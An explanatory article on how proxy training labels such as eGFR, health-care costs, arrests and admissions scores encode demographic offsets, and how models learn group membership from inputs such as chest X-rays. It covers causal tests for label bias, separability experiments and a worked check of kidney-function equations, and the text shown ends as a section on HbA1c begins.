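# Training labels that record demographic group instead of the target condition: clinical proxies and reward labels

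## What a proxy label is and how group traits get into it

A supervised machine-learning model learns from examples paired with answers, called labels. Often nobody has recorded the answer developers want, such as a patient's need for care or the true quality of a job applicant or a chatbot's reply. Developers then train on a substitute, called a proxy label, such as a laboratory value, a bill, a diagnosis code or a user's rating. A proxy works well as long as it tracks the target in the same way for everyone. If it runs higher or lower in one demographic group for reasons unrelated to the target, a model can predict the proxy well by recognising the group.

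In a simple example of this, Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict testosterone from photographs of the back of the eye (*Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*). Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation between people (an R² of 0.54), but networks trained only on women or only on men accounted for almost none of it (0.03 and 0.04). The original network had in effect learned to tell men from women, which doesn't help a doctor determine whether a man has low testosterone.

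Nothing suggests that the hormone measurements were wrong, and the sexes do differ in testosterone. The case shows how readily a model relies on group membership. The problem is worse when the label itself is flawed, so that part of its difference between groups does not reflect a difference in what the developer wants to predict.

### Terms

The target condition is what developers want a model to predict or reward, such as kidney disease, need for care or a good answer. The proxy label is the recorded quantity they train the model on instead. Some proxy labels are biomarkers, which are biological quantities, such as blood creatinine or HbA1c, that doctors measure as signs of a condition. A group trait is a demographic attribute such as age, sex, race, dialect or nationality.

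AUC, the usual score for a model that sorts cases into two classes, is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Gerrits and colleagues also trained a network to predict sex from the eye photographs, and it reached an AUC of 0.97. When a model predicts the group, its AUC measures separability, which is how well the model can recover the group from its inputs.

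The gap between target and label has other names in the literature. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) distinguish an "ideal target" from an "actual target" and use "label choice bias" for cases where the two diverge. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the term "proxy-construct mismatch", and one of its examples is graduation as a stand-in for academic success.

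### The test for label bias

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) gives the example of self-reported height on dating websites. Men and women both overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more. Men are also taller on average, so the reported heights reflect two differences between the sexes, one in actual height and one in exaggeration. If men still report greater heights than women of the same measured height, the label carries information about sex that is not information about height.

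Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, put the comparison into symbols. Write Y for the target condition, Y' for the proxy label and A for the group. Where the target causes the label, as an illness causes a test result, the label is unbiased if

Y' ⊥ A | Y

In words: among people with the same Y, the label does not depend on the group. If it still does, there is label bias. The average size of the dependence is the group offset,

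E[Y' | Y = y, A = a] − E[Y' | Y = y, A = b],

the mean difference in the label between two groups, a and b, whose target condition is the same.

The offset is normally unknown, but researchers can build a dataset in which they know it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, took 1,112 applications to a master's program, each with an admissions score between 4 and 20, and treated those scores as the truth. They then created a biased label by adding a random amount with mean b to every man's score and subtracting a random amount with the same mean from every woman's. On average, a man's label is therefore 2b higher than that of a woman with the same original score. The largest b they tried was 2.5, which produces a five-point gap on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17.

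Some labels come before the target instead of after it. A developer who wants to predict strokes ten years from now might train on today's blood pressure, which is a cause of strokes and not a result of them. For a label upstream of the target, Mhasawade and colleagues reverse the condition:

Y ⊥ A | Y'

If blood pressure is a good proxy label for stroke risk, people with the same reading should have the same risk whatever their group. If one group has a higher risk at the same reading, something connected with the group affects the target (stroke) in a way that the label (blood pressure) doesn't capture.

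A good label can look biased if the label is held fixed and the target compared, rather than the reverse. Suppose that a diagnostic test detects 90% of sick people and clears 90% of healthy people in both groups, and that 10% of one group and 30% of the other have the disease. The test result depends on disease status, so the right check is whether people with the same disease status get the same rate of positive results in both groups, and here they do exactly. Yet among people who test positive, 50% of the low-prevalence group are sick, against 79% of the high-prevalence group. An analyst who compared disease rates among people with the same test result would wrongly conclude that the test is biased.

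Mhasawade and colleagues consider only causal diagrams in which a model's other inputs affect the later variable solely through the earlier one. They also note that the condition alone does not determine whether a model trained on the label has sufficiency with respect to the target, which is what matters for decisions. Sufficiency means that people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group. A biased label will usually break sufficiency, but proving that it must requires further assumptions.

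The larger obstacle is that the condition includes Y, which nobody has data on. Testing the condition therefore requires a second indicator of the target condition, one whose errors are thought not to depend on group.

### Real differences, random noise and unrepresentative samples

If a disease is more common in old people, a good label for it should be positive more often in old people. A raw difference in label rates between groups is therefore no evidence of label bias.

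Designers of educational and psychological tests have worked on this distinction for decades. They call a real group difference in the trait "impact", and they use "differential item functioning" (DIF) for a question that works differently for equally able people in different groups. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) defines DIF by the same conditional independence as above, with the trait in place of Y.

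It is hard to tell a real group difference in ability from bias in the questions using answers alone. Wallin and Huang (2026) give an example in *Differential Item Functioning* with five test questions. Three work the same way in both groups, while the fourth and fifth favour one group by 0.6 and 0.8 on a log-odds scale. If an analyst who does not know this assumes the fifth question is fair and judges the others against it, the three fair questions appear to disadvantage that group by 0.8, and the group's estimated average ability rises by 0.8. Both accounts imply exactly the same pattern of answers, so collecting more answers cannot show which is right. The analyst needs outside knowledge of which question is fair.

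Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion for clinical data in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*: observational records alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Anyone who claims to have found label bias in such records needs a further assumption and should state it.

A real difference between groups can have an unjust cause. Jones and Glocker (2025) give an example in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, where unequal access to health care makes a disease more common in one racial group. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, warn that a dataset would reflect social inequalities even if it were recorded without error. A label that accurately records such a difference passes the test for label bias,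 but Jones and Glocker argue that deciding whether a model should use the difference requires causal and ethical assumptions that the data cannot supply.

Random label errors do less harm than systematic ones. Petersen and colleagues explain that if labels are wrong completely at random within each group, a model can still learn the correct boundary between sick and healthy, although it needs more data, and its real accuracy may be higher than its measured accuracy. Systematic errors, such as the underdiagnosis of one group, shift the boundary the model learns.

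In an intermediate case, the errors are random but more frequent in one group. Petersen and colleagues cite chest X-ray datasets in which the oldest patients had the most label errors. Suppose random errors flip 10% of younger patients' labels and 20% of older patients' labels. Then 90% of sick younger patients and 80% of sick older patients have a positive label, and the strict condition fails. Petersen and colleagues would still class this as noise, since a 50% cut-off falls in the right place for both groups. But it can do more harm if a hospital ranks patients by score, because a model that fits these labels perfectly gives a plainly sick younger patient a score of 0.9 and an equally sick older patient 0.8.

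An unrepresentative sample is a separate problem from a biased label. Too few members of a group appear in the data, or those who appear are unlike the rest of the group, though the labels may be right for everyone included. Better sampling fixes this but not a biased label, because a model trained on more records with the same offset only learns the offset more precisely. Poor access to care can cause both problems, because people who never see a doctor are missing from the dataset, and people who rarely see one have sparse records that make them look healthy.

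### Four routes into the label

Group traits enter a proxy label most plainly when the formula for the label takes the group as an input. Equations for eGFR, an estimate of kidney function, combine blood creatinine with age and sex, and older versions also included race. The group term is visible in the formula, but the formula alone doesn't show whether that term removes a group offset from the biomarker or introduces one.

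Measuring devices can also work less well on some groups' bodies. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from light absorbed by the skin, performs poorly in Black patients. They attribute this to an unrepresentative sample, since the device's developers probably calibrated it mostly on White patients. When another developer uses the readings as labels for blood oxygen, the sampling problem becomes label bias in the new model.

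The third way group traits get into a label is through access to care and record-keeping. This affects any label that exists only if someone sought treatment, received it and had it recorded. Health-care cost is the standard example. Black patients in the United States who need care are less likely to get it, so their care costs less than that of equally sick White patients.

Lastly, raters differ in how they judge and in whom they judge. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a less experienced radiologist at a hospital that mainly serves one population. The radiologist's mistakes then fall mostly on that population, even if nobody is prejudiced. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) also counts differences in annotation style as label bias, such as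 looser outlines around skin lesions on darker skin. Models trained on ratings of an AI assistant's answers are exposed to the same kinds of differences between raters.

### Why ordinary validation misses the problem

Developers usually test a model by training it on part of the data and comparing its predictions with the labels in the rest. Those labels come from the same formula, device, billing office or raters as the training labels, so a model that has learned the group offset scores better for it. Jones and Glocker point out that even a model with no error on its validation set would reproduce the bias. Comparing accuracy between groups does not help either if the comparison uses the same label. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes that an algorithm can meet group-fairness criteria and still predict the wrong quantity.

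Biased validation labels can also cause their own problems. Stanley and colleagues trained a model to recognise dense breast tissue on mammograms. They first took the patients in the second-densest category whose images came from one manufacturer's scanners, and relabelled 30% of them as "not dense". That manufacturer's scanners produced 89% of the images. They then set the model's cut-off to give a 10% false-positive rate on the validation set.

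The model found 89.8% of the truly dense cases from those scanners when the validation labels were correct, but only 51.8% when they carried the same errors as the training data. This is probably because relabelled dense cases counted as false alarms, which raised the cut-off. The groups were scanner makers and the errors were artificial, so we can infer little about any real demographic group from the size of the drop, but the mechanism does not depend on what the groups are.

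A biased label can make gaps between groups look smaller or larger than they are, so an auditor cannot assume that it hides them. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) calls this distortion the "biased ruler" effect. *False Confidence* (2026) scored the same predictions on 76 images of the cervical spine against experts' outlines and against outlines from another model. Average overlap rose from about 0.89 with the experts' outlines to about 0.97 with the automated ones, because the two models shared some training data. The gap between age groups shrank, but the scores also became so uniform that the smaller gap was now statistically significant. In an earlier study that *False Confidence* discusses, biased labels had made the gap look larger than it was.

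Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Ground(less) Truth* that the error comes from treating measurement and prediction as one step. Choosing a label assumes that it measures the target condition, but held-out data test only how well the model predicts the label. To test the measurement assumption they recommend, among other checks, the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which one imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what would still be wrong with using it. A perfect forecast of next year's health-care costs, for example, would still rank a sick patient who cannot get treatment below an equally sick one who can.

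## How a model learns the group from a biased label

### A worked example

Suppose that two groups are the same size and that 20% of the people in each have a disease. The proxy label is a diagnosis code. It catches 90% of sick people in both groups, but it also marks 5% of healthy people in group 1 and 15% of healthy people in group 2 as sick. The share of people with a positive label is then

group 1: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.22

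group 2: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.30

A model given only each person's group does best by scoring everyone in group 1 at 0.22 and everyone in group 2 at 0.30. Group 2 supplies about 58% of the positive labels and 47% of the negative ones. With only two scores, and ties counting as half, the AUC against the labels is one half plus half the difference between those shares, or about 0.55. Against the disease itself, the AUC is exactly 0.50, because each group contains half the sick people and half the healthy people.

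An AUC of 0.55 is low, but training favors even a small reduction in error. A model that ignored the group would score everyone at 0.26, the overall rate of positive labels. Its mean squared error on the label would be 0.1924, against 0.1908 for the model that uses the group. On the disease, the model that ignores the group has the lower error, 0.1636 against 0.1652. Using the group therefore lowers the error on the label by 0.0016 and raises the error on the disease by the same amount, but a developer who has only the labels can't measure the increase.

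Most models also receive some evidence about the disease. Let p be the chance that a person is sick given that evidence, and suppose the label's error rates given above hold whatever the evidence. The best prediction of the label is 0.05 + 0.85p in group 1 and 0.15 + 0.75p in group 2. The gap is ten percentage points when the evidence rules out disease and shrinks to zero when the evidence makes disease certain. If a hospital offers follow-up to everyone with a predicted score of at least 0.30, a patient in group 2 qualifies with a 20% chance of disease, while a patient in group 1 needs about a 29% chance.

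A theorem in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives a general condition under which an extra input does this kind of harm. It compares two models trained on the same proxy label, one with an additional input. If the larger model's predictions are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the target among people who are alike on all the other inputs, the smaller model predicts the target at least as well. In the worked example, the correlation is zero.

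A feature can be correlated with the true outcome in one direction and with a biased label in the other, as can happen when arrests are used to measure crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where fewer offences are enough to produce that record. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably offended less and is less likely to offend again, yet is more likely to be rearrested. A model trained on arrests that uses neighbourhood as a feature will therefore raise that person's risk score when it should lower it.

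Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the effect of adding location as an input, using 25,918 felony cases from one US county. They trained models on real rearrests and simulated true reoffending, which nobody can observe. Adding location made predictions of reoffending worse when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, but improved them when they assumed a strong enough relation in the opposite direction. Nobody can tell from the arrest data which assumption is right. They also proved that extra inputs don't make predictions worse on average if the label differs from the target only by random noise unrelated to the inputs.

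### The bias decomposition

Isley and colleagues derive a formula for how much of a group offset reaches a model. Write the label as Y' = Y + D, where Y is the true score and D is the error in the label. Let R be the information the model receives about an applicant. A model that predicts the label as well as R allows will output

E[Y' | R] = E[Y | R] + E[D | R]

The first term on the right is the best prediction of the true score. The second is the model's best guess at the error in the label. To work it out, Isley and colleagues assume that the error depends only on the applicant's group. Let d(m) be the average error for men, d(w) the average error for women, and π the probability, given R, that the applicant is a man. Then

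E[D | R] = d(m) × π + d(w) × (1 − π) = d(w) + [d(m) − d(w)] × π

Nobody has told the model the applicant's gender, but its score rises with the probability that the applicant is a man.

They measure bias with an audit. For each application they create a male version and a female version, which differ in name, pronouns and other explicit cues, and then average the difference between the two scores. The constant d(w) is the same in both versions and cancels out, which leaves

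bias of the model = bias under true labels + [d(m) − d(w)] × average change in π

The bias under true labels is the bias the audit would find if the developer had trained on Y itself. It need not be zero, so a biased model does not prove that the label is biased. In the admissions data it was −0.64 points (± 0.56), so a model trained on the original scores slightly favoured the female versions. Isley and colleagues suggest that the model's inputs left out something that matters for admission and is more common among women, so gender served as a substitute for it. They suggest that missing information about candidates could also explain why a hiring tool at Amazon reportedly marked down résumés containing the word "women's", which most people blame on biased hiring records.

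The difference d(m) − d(w) is the group offset, which is 2b in the admissions data.

The last factor measures how strongly the inputs reveal the group. It is 0 if swapping the gender cues leaves π unchanged, and 1 if the swap moves the model's probability that the applicant is a man from 0 to 1. Isley and colleagues measured it at 0.91. At b = 2.5, the formula therefore predicts a bias of 5 × 0.91 − 0.64, or about 3.9 points in favour of men.

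In the worked example, the model that received only the group is the extreme case. Because it has no bias under true labels and its inputs reveal the group completely, it passes on the whole difference of eight percentage points.

The assumption about D is strong because it requires the error within each group to be unrelated to anything else in the inputs. The worked example violates this assumption once the model receives evidence about the disease, because the extra false positives occur only among healthy people. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) studies errors of this kind, whose rate depends on both the group and the true class. No single offset describes these errors, although the model still scores one group too high.

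The assumption also fails if evaluators reward a trait that is merely more common in one group. In a separate test, Isley and colleagues added points for applicants who majored in business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and penalised everyone else. A model can learn to overvalue those majors without any information about gender. An audit that swaps names and pronouns would not detect this, because both versions of an application list the same major.

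The formula describes a model that has learned the label perfectly. Isley and colleagues show that it holds almost exactly for ridge regression, a form of linear regression, even with limited data. It was less accurate for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

### The admissions experiment

To test the formula, Isley and colleagues used the 1,112 master's applications and artificially biased scores described earlier. They used an OpenAI model to convert each applicant's résumé, transcripts, recommendation letters and essays into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, for a total of about 1,000 numbers per applicant. They left out gender and other explicit demographic fields, but a simple model could still predict gender from the rest with an AUC of 99.6%.

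They then trained ridge regression models on the biased scores, ranked applicants by predicted score and admitted the top 20%. The measured bias rose with b roughly as the formula predicts. The share of women admitted fell steeply, to about zero at b = 2.5. The average original score of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

The result is so extreme partly because the programme takes only the top fifth. The five-point gap at b = 2.5 is also large compared with the spread of the original scores. When the inputs reveal gender almost perfectly, nearly all of that gap appears in the predictions, and few women can offset it.

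Isley and colleagues chose the size of the bias, so their experiment shows how a bias spreads, not how large it is in practice. In the original scores, they found no significant gap between men and women after adjusting for the criteria that admissions officers use (0.17 points in favour of men, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41).

With a second embedding model, gender was almost as easy to recover (AUC 98.2%), but swapping the cues changed π by only 0.67 on average, compared with 0.91 for the first model. At the same b, the formula therefore predicts that the audit will show about a quarter less of the offset. AUC is only a rough guide to how much bias gets through because it depends only on whether men rank above women. It doesn't measure how far the probability moves when the explicit cues change, which is what the formula uses.

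Isley and colleagues also repeated the experiment with race, giving white applicants the advantage. They used only domestic applicants because race was missing for most others. Race was predictable from the embeddings with an AUC of 91.9%, and models trained on the embeddings again reproduced the bias.

### Why deleting the demographic field does not help

The admissions models never had a gender field. Isley and colleagues also made a neutral version of each application, replacing names with a placeholder and "he" or "she" with "they". A model trained on embeddings of these versions still predicted gender with an AUC of 81.3%. An admissions model that sees only these neutral versions passes the audit automatically, because the male and female versions of each application become identical. It can still use the remaining clues to give men higher scores.

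Models can detect a group trait in medical images even when experts cannot. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists cannot do reliably. In three large datasets, the models identified Black patients with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99. On X-rays from other hospitals, the AUCs were between 0.96 and 0.98. Models also predicted race from neck X-rays, with an AUC of 0.92, and from mammograms, with an AUC of 0.84.

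Banerjee and colleagues looked for a simple feature that would explain how models predict race from X-rays and that a developer could remove. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.55, and the recorded diseases reached at most 0.61. With bone density information removed from the X-rays, models still predicted race with an AUC of 0.94 or higher. The signal wasn't confined to one part of the body or one level of image detail. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), earlier work identified race from the distribution of grey levels alone, with all anatomical structure discarded.

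A model can learn features that predict race without being trained to predict it. Banerjee and colleagues took a model trained only to find disease on chest X-rays, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal features, with an AUC of 0.86. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports similar findings for three general-purpose image models. On one chest X-ray dataset, AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.78 for race, from 0.78 to 0.90 for age and from 0.89 to 1.00 for sex. These results do not prove that a model uses demographic information for diagnosis, but a model can use it if it helps predict the label.

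Health insurance is a weaker case, but it matters because it is closely tied to access to care. *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can distinguish patients with public insurance from those with private insurance. The study excluded people aged 65 or over, who get public insurance because of their age, and images with any recorded abnormality or medical device. The best models reached AUCs of 0.70 and 0.68 on two datasets, while a model trained on randomly assigned insurance labels did no better than guessing.

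Age, race and sex together predicted insurance with an AUC of only 0.59, so the image models were probably not just inferring insurance from demographics. On the larger dataset, the AUC was still 0.70 when Chen and colleagues used only White patients. When they divided each X-ray into nine squares, blanking out any one square barely lowered the AUC, so cropping the image would not remove the signal.

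Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have detected lasting physical effects of poverty, or differences in equipment or in how staff took the images, but the source of the signal is unclear. Its source matters less for label bias than its strength. A model with an AUC of 0.70 often predicts a patient's insurance incorrectly, so it can reproduce only part of a label offset tied to insurance.

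### How separability determines who is harmed

The admissions formula treats the offset as a fixed number of points. Jones and Glocker give a more general version for labels that are either positive or negative:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x)

The chance that an image x has a positive label is the average of the chances for each group a, weighted by the probability, given the image, that the patient belongs to that group. If the image reveals the group, one weight is close to 1 and the model in effect learns separate rules for each group, including any errors in that group's labels. If the image reveals nothing about the group, the model applies the same blend of rules to every patient, which spreads the errors across everyone.

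Wang and colleagues give an example with two groups, each half truly positive. The first group has 100 people, all correctly labeled. The second has 400 people. Its true positives are labeled correctly, but 70% of its true negatives are labeled positive. The best model that can tell the groups apart classifies the first group perfectly and labels everyone in the second positive. When a model cannot tell the groups apart, their true negatives are pooled, with 140 positive labels and 110 negative ones. The model therefore labels everyone positive, even in the first group, where all the original labels were correct.

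Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) tested the effect on real images in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*. They first measured separability for eleven combinations of dataset and group trait, drawn from five datasets.

| Images | Trait | AUC for predicting the group |
|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | Sex | 0.64 |
| Skin photographs | Sex | 0.72 |
| Skin photographs | Age | 0.80 |
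| Eye photographs | Age | 0.81 |
| Skin photographs | Skin type | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays (two datasets) | Age | 0.92 and 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays (two datasets) | Race | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| Chest X-rays (two datasets) | Sex | 0.98 and 0.99 |

They then simulated underdiagnosis by relabelling a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. For each combination, they trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original labels, then tested all twenty on the original labels.

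Where separability was below 0.9, the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy in either group. Above 0.9, accuracy fell in the mislabelled group, and it tended to fall further as separability rose. The other group was mostly unaffected, except that when the groups were men and women in one of the chest X-ray datasets, accuracy also fell for men, whose labels were correct. Jones and colleagues think that the model had learned separate rules for men and women and so had fewer examples for each.

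Low separability can protect the mislabelled group in borderline cases. Suppose that patients with a certain appearance are split equally between two groups, and that 60% of them are sick in each group. If a quarter of the sick patients in one group are labelled negative, only 45% of that group's patients with this appearance have a positive label. A model that can tell the groups apart scores these patients at 0.45 and, with a cut-off of 0.5, misses the sick ones. A model that cannot tell them apart scores everyone with this appearance at 0.525, the average of the two groups' rates, and so still catches the sick patients in the mislabelled group.

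This protection requires enough correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. With more errors, or a larger mislabelled group, the average also drops below the cut-off and both groups suffer. Jones and colleagues warn that comparing accuracy between groups would not then reveal the damage, because it is about equal in each.

The 0.9 figure is not a safety limit. The combinations above it all used chest X-rays, while those below it all used skin or eye photographs, so image type may explain part of the difference. A low AUC can also mean that the model predicting the group had too little data. Jones and colleagues reached only 0.64 when predicting sex from eye photographs in their smallest dataset, whereas Gerrits and colleagues reached 0.97 with a different set.

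Stanley and colleagues avoided the first problem by using the same mammograms throughout and changing only how the images were grouped. In one test they assigned images to three groups at random, so that no model could tell the groups apart, and then mislabelled some dense cases in one group as described earlier. The model found about 91% of dense cases in every group when the cut-off was chosen on correct labels, almost the same as without the errors. It found about 83% in every group when the cut-off was chosen on labels containing the same errors.

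They also grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a model could identify perfectly. When the errors affected only Fujifilm scanners, which produced 2.7% of the images, the model found 75% of the dense cases on those scanners, down from 92%. For the manufacturer with the most images, the share stayed at 91%. Correct validation labels did not prevent this, because a single cut-off for all images depends mainly on the largest group. Bad labels for a small, easily recognised group can thus harm almost only that group, while overall accuracy barely changes.

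Biased labels can also make the group easier to predict from a model's internal features. Jones and colleagues retrained only the final layer of their disease models to predict the group trait. In models trained on the altered labels, the trait was easier to predict from the features when it was easier to predict from the images themselves. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant relation of this kind.

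Parikh and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied the amount of bias in the labels. They trained models to outline regions in photographs of faces, and shrank the outlines for a growing share of the women while leaving the men's unchanged. As that share rose from zero to 100%, the distance between the model's average features for men and for women grew from 7.5 to 19.0. The initial distance may reflect real differences in appearance, but the photographs were the same throughout, so the increase came from the labels.

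## Checking a laboratory value before using it as a label

A developer can check a laboratory value for a group offset before training anything on it. A sensible order is to read the formula that produces the value, compare groups that have the same result on a more direct reference measurement, look for errors in the measuring device, and work out how the cut-off affects each group. A value can pass the easy early checks and still fail a later one.

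### Reading the formula

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter per minute. Doctors can measure it by giving a patient a tracer and tracking how fast the kidneys remove it, but this takes too much effort for routine use. Laboratories usually estimate GFR from blood creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly. They report the estimate, eGFR, in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface, the unit of all GFR figures below. An eGFR under 60 is a common sign of chronic kidney disease, and developers often use it as a label.

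Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) published a creatinine equation known as CKD-EPI 2021 in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age (× 1.012 if female)

Scr is blood creatinine in mg/dL. The constant κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. The min and max terms make the estimate fall slowly as creatinine rises towards κ and steeply above it.

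Take a man and a woman, both aged 75 and both with a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL. That is above κ for each of them, so the min term equals 1 and drops out:

man: 142 × (1.0/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^75 = 142 × 0.881 × 0.627 ≈ 78

woman: 142 × (1.0/0.7)^−1.200 × 0.9938^75 × 1.012 = 142 × 0.652 × 0.627 × 1.012 ≈ 59

With a cut-off of 60, the woman gets a positive label for kidney disease and the man does not, although their blood results are the same. The difference comes from κ, which lowers her estimate by 26% relative to his. The factor marked "if female" raises her estimate by 1.2%, so anyone who looked only at that factor would get the direction of the difference wrong.

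This difference is not an error in itself, because women have less muscle than men on average and so produce less creatinine. A woman with the same blood level as a man is therefore probably clearing it more slowly. The sex terms are meant to remove this group offset, so a developer who trained on raw creatinine to keep sex out of the label would put the offset back.

The age term works in a similar way, since people tend to lose muscle as they age. At the same creatinine, a 75-year-old's estimate is 22% lower than a 35-year-old's. *Kidney function estimation equations*, a review, criticises the 2009 version of the equation for assuming that the relation between creatinine and GFR stays constant from age 18. The 2021 version also applies a single yearly factor to all adults.

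These terms correct for the average member of a group, because the formula includes no measurement of muscle. The estimate will tend to be too low for a muscular woman of 75 and too high for a frail man of the same age.

The 2009 equation also had a race term, which multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159. Earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR. The term raised an estimate of 55 to 64, which is above the cut-off. Critics objected that race is a social category and that the term ignored diversity within racial groups, and some hospitals stopped applying it.

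In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology formed a task force on the use of race in estimating GFR. After ten months' work, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, it recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt the 2021 equation, which has no race term. Finding out what happened to the offset requires comparing the new equation's estimates with measured GFR.

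### Comparing groups with the same kidney function

Inker and colleagues checked several equations against measured GFR in 4,050 people from 12 studies, 579 of whom were Black. The table gives the median error of each estimate. A plus sign means the estimate was too high.

| Equation | Black participants | Non-Black participants | Black minus non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine, with race term | +3.7 | +0.5 | +3.2 |
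| 2009 creatinine, race term dropped | −7.1 | +0.5 | −7.6 |
| 2021 creatinine | −3.6 | +3.9 | −7.6 |
| 2012 cystatin C | +0.1 | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| 2021 creatinine and cystatin C | −0.1 | +2.9 | −3.0 |

The last column approximates the group offset defined earlier, but it averages over all levels of kidney function instead of holding GFR at one value. Taking race out of the creatinine equation reversed the direction of the gap and widened it from 3.2 to 7.6.

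Dropping the race term without refitting the equation puts all of the error on Black patients. Inker and colleagues refitted the equation without race, and the resulting 2021 version splits the error between Black and other patients. They also varied the share of Black participants in the fitting data from 0 to 100%. This changed how the error was split but not the gap between the groups, so a more representative sample would not have closed it.

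Adding a second biomarker helped more. Cystatin C is another substance in the blood that the kidneys filter, and the equation based on it alone has never included race. That equation's gap was small enough to be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 2.5). But a label with a small gap can still be wrong for many individuals. The cystatin C equation put 63% of Black and 66% of non-Black participants in the correct stage of kidney function, compared with 68% and 70% for the 2021 equation that uses both biomarkers.

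These results apply to adults well enough to be outpatients, and they compare only two racial groups. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* mentions preliminary data in which the 2009 creatinine equation substantially overestimated GFR in Indians, whom Inker and colleagues would count as non-Black.

Laboratories also differ in the equation they use. The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine still supports using the 2009 equation with its race term removed, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes. A dataset that pools eGFR values from American and European hospitals may therefore contain labels with different offsets. Developers can avoid this by collecting the creatinine values and computing eGFR with one equation.

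### Whether a better equation gives a better model

The equation that uses both creatinine and cystatin C is more accurate than the one that uses creatinine alone, so it might also give a better training label. An, Vaghefi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Examination of alternative eGFR definitions on the performance of deep learning models*, using photographs of the back of the eye from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They labelled each person twice, once with the 2021 creatinine equation and once with the 2021 equation that uses both. For each label they trained five networks, four on photographs alone and one that also received age, sex and ethnicity.

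Networks trained on the creatinine label had an average AUC of 0.68 when tested on that label, and networks trained on the label with cystatin C had an average of 0.75 when tested on theirs. The gain of 0.072 was statistically significant. When all the networks were tested on whether a person had a recorded diagnosis of chronic renal failure, the gain shrank to 0.014 and was no longer significant (p = 0.136).

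The larger figure compares scores on two different labels, and a label that is easier to predict from a photograph isn't necessarily closer to the disease. The smaller figure is fairer because both sets of networks were scored on the same label. It comes from only five pairs of related networks, so the comparison could have missed a small real improvement. Even so, the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.04, whose upper end is only about half the gain on the networks' own labels.

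Adding age, sex and ethnicity as inputs affected the detection of diagnosed renal failure more than the choice of equation did. Among the networks trained on the creatinine label, the one given these details detected diagnosed renal failure with an AUC of 0.745, compared with 0.699 for the best of the four given only photographs. On the label they were trained on, the figures were 0.747 and 0.681. Some of the advantage on the eGFR label is built in, because the equation uses age and sex.

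The diagnosis codes are an imperfect check. Doctors use eGFR when they diagnose kidney disease, so a code can reflect errors in the equation the laboratory used at the time. Codes also exist only for people whose disease a doctor found and recorded. An and colleagues note that a proper diagnosis also depends on protein in the urine and the underlying cause, and they recommend adding such data to future labels.

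### HbA1c at equal glucose

A biomarker can read higher in one demographic group than in another at the same severity of the underlying condition, even if its calculation uses no demographic data. HbA1c is the percentage of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, that has glucose attached to it. Because red cells live for about 120 days, HbA1c reflects average blood glucose over the previous two to three months. Doctors diagnose prediabetes from 5.7% and diabetes from 6.5%.

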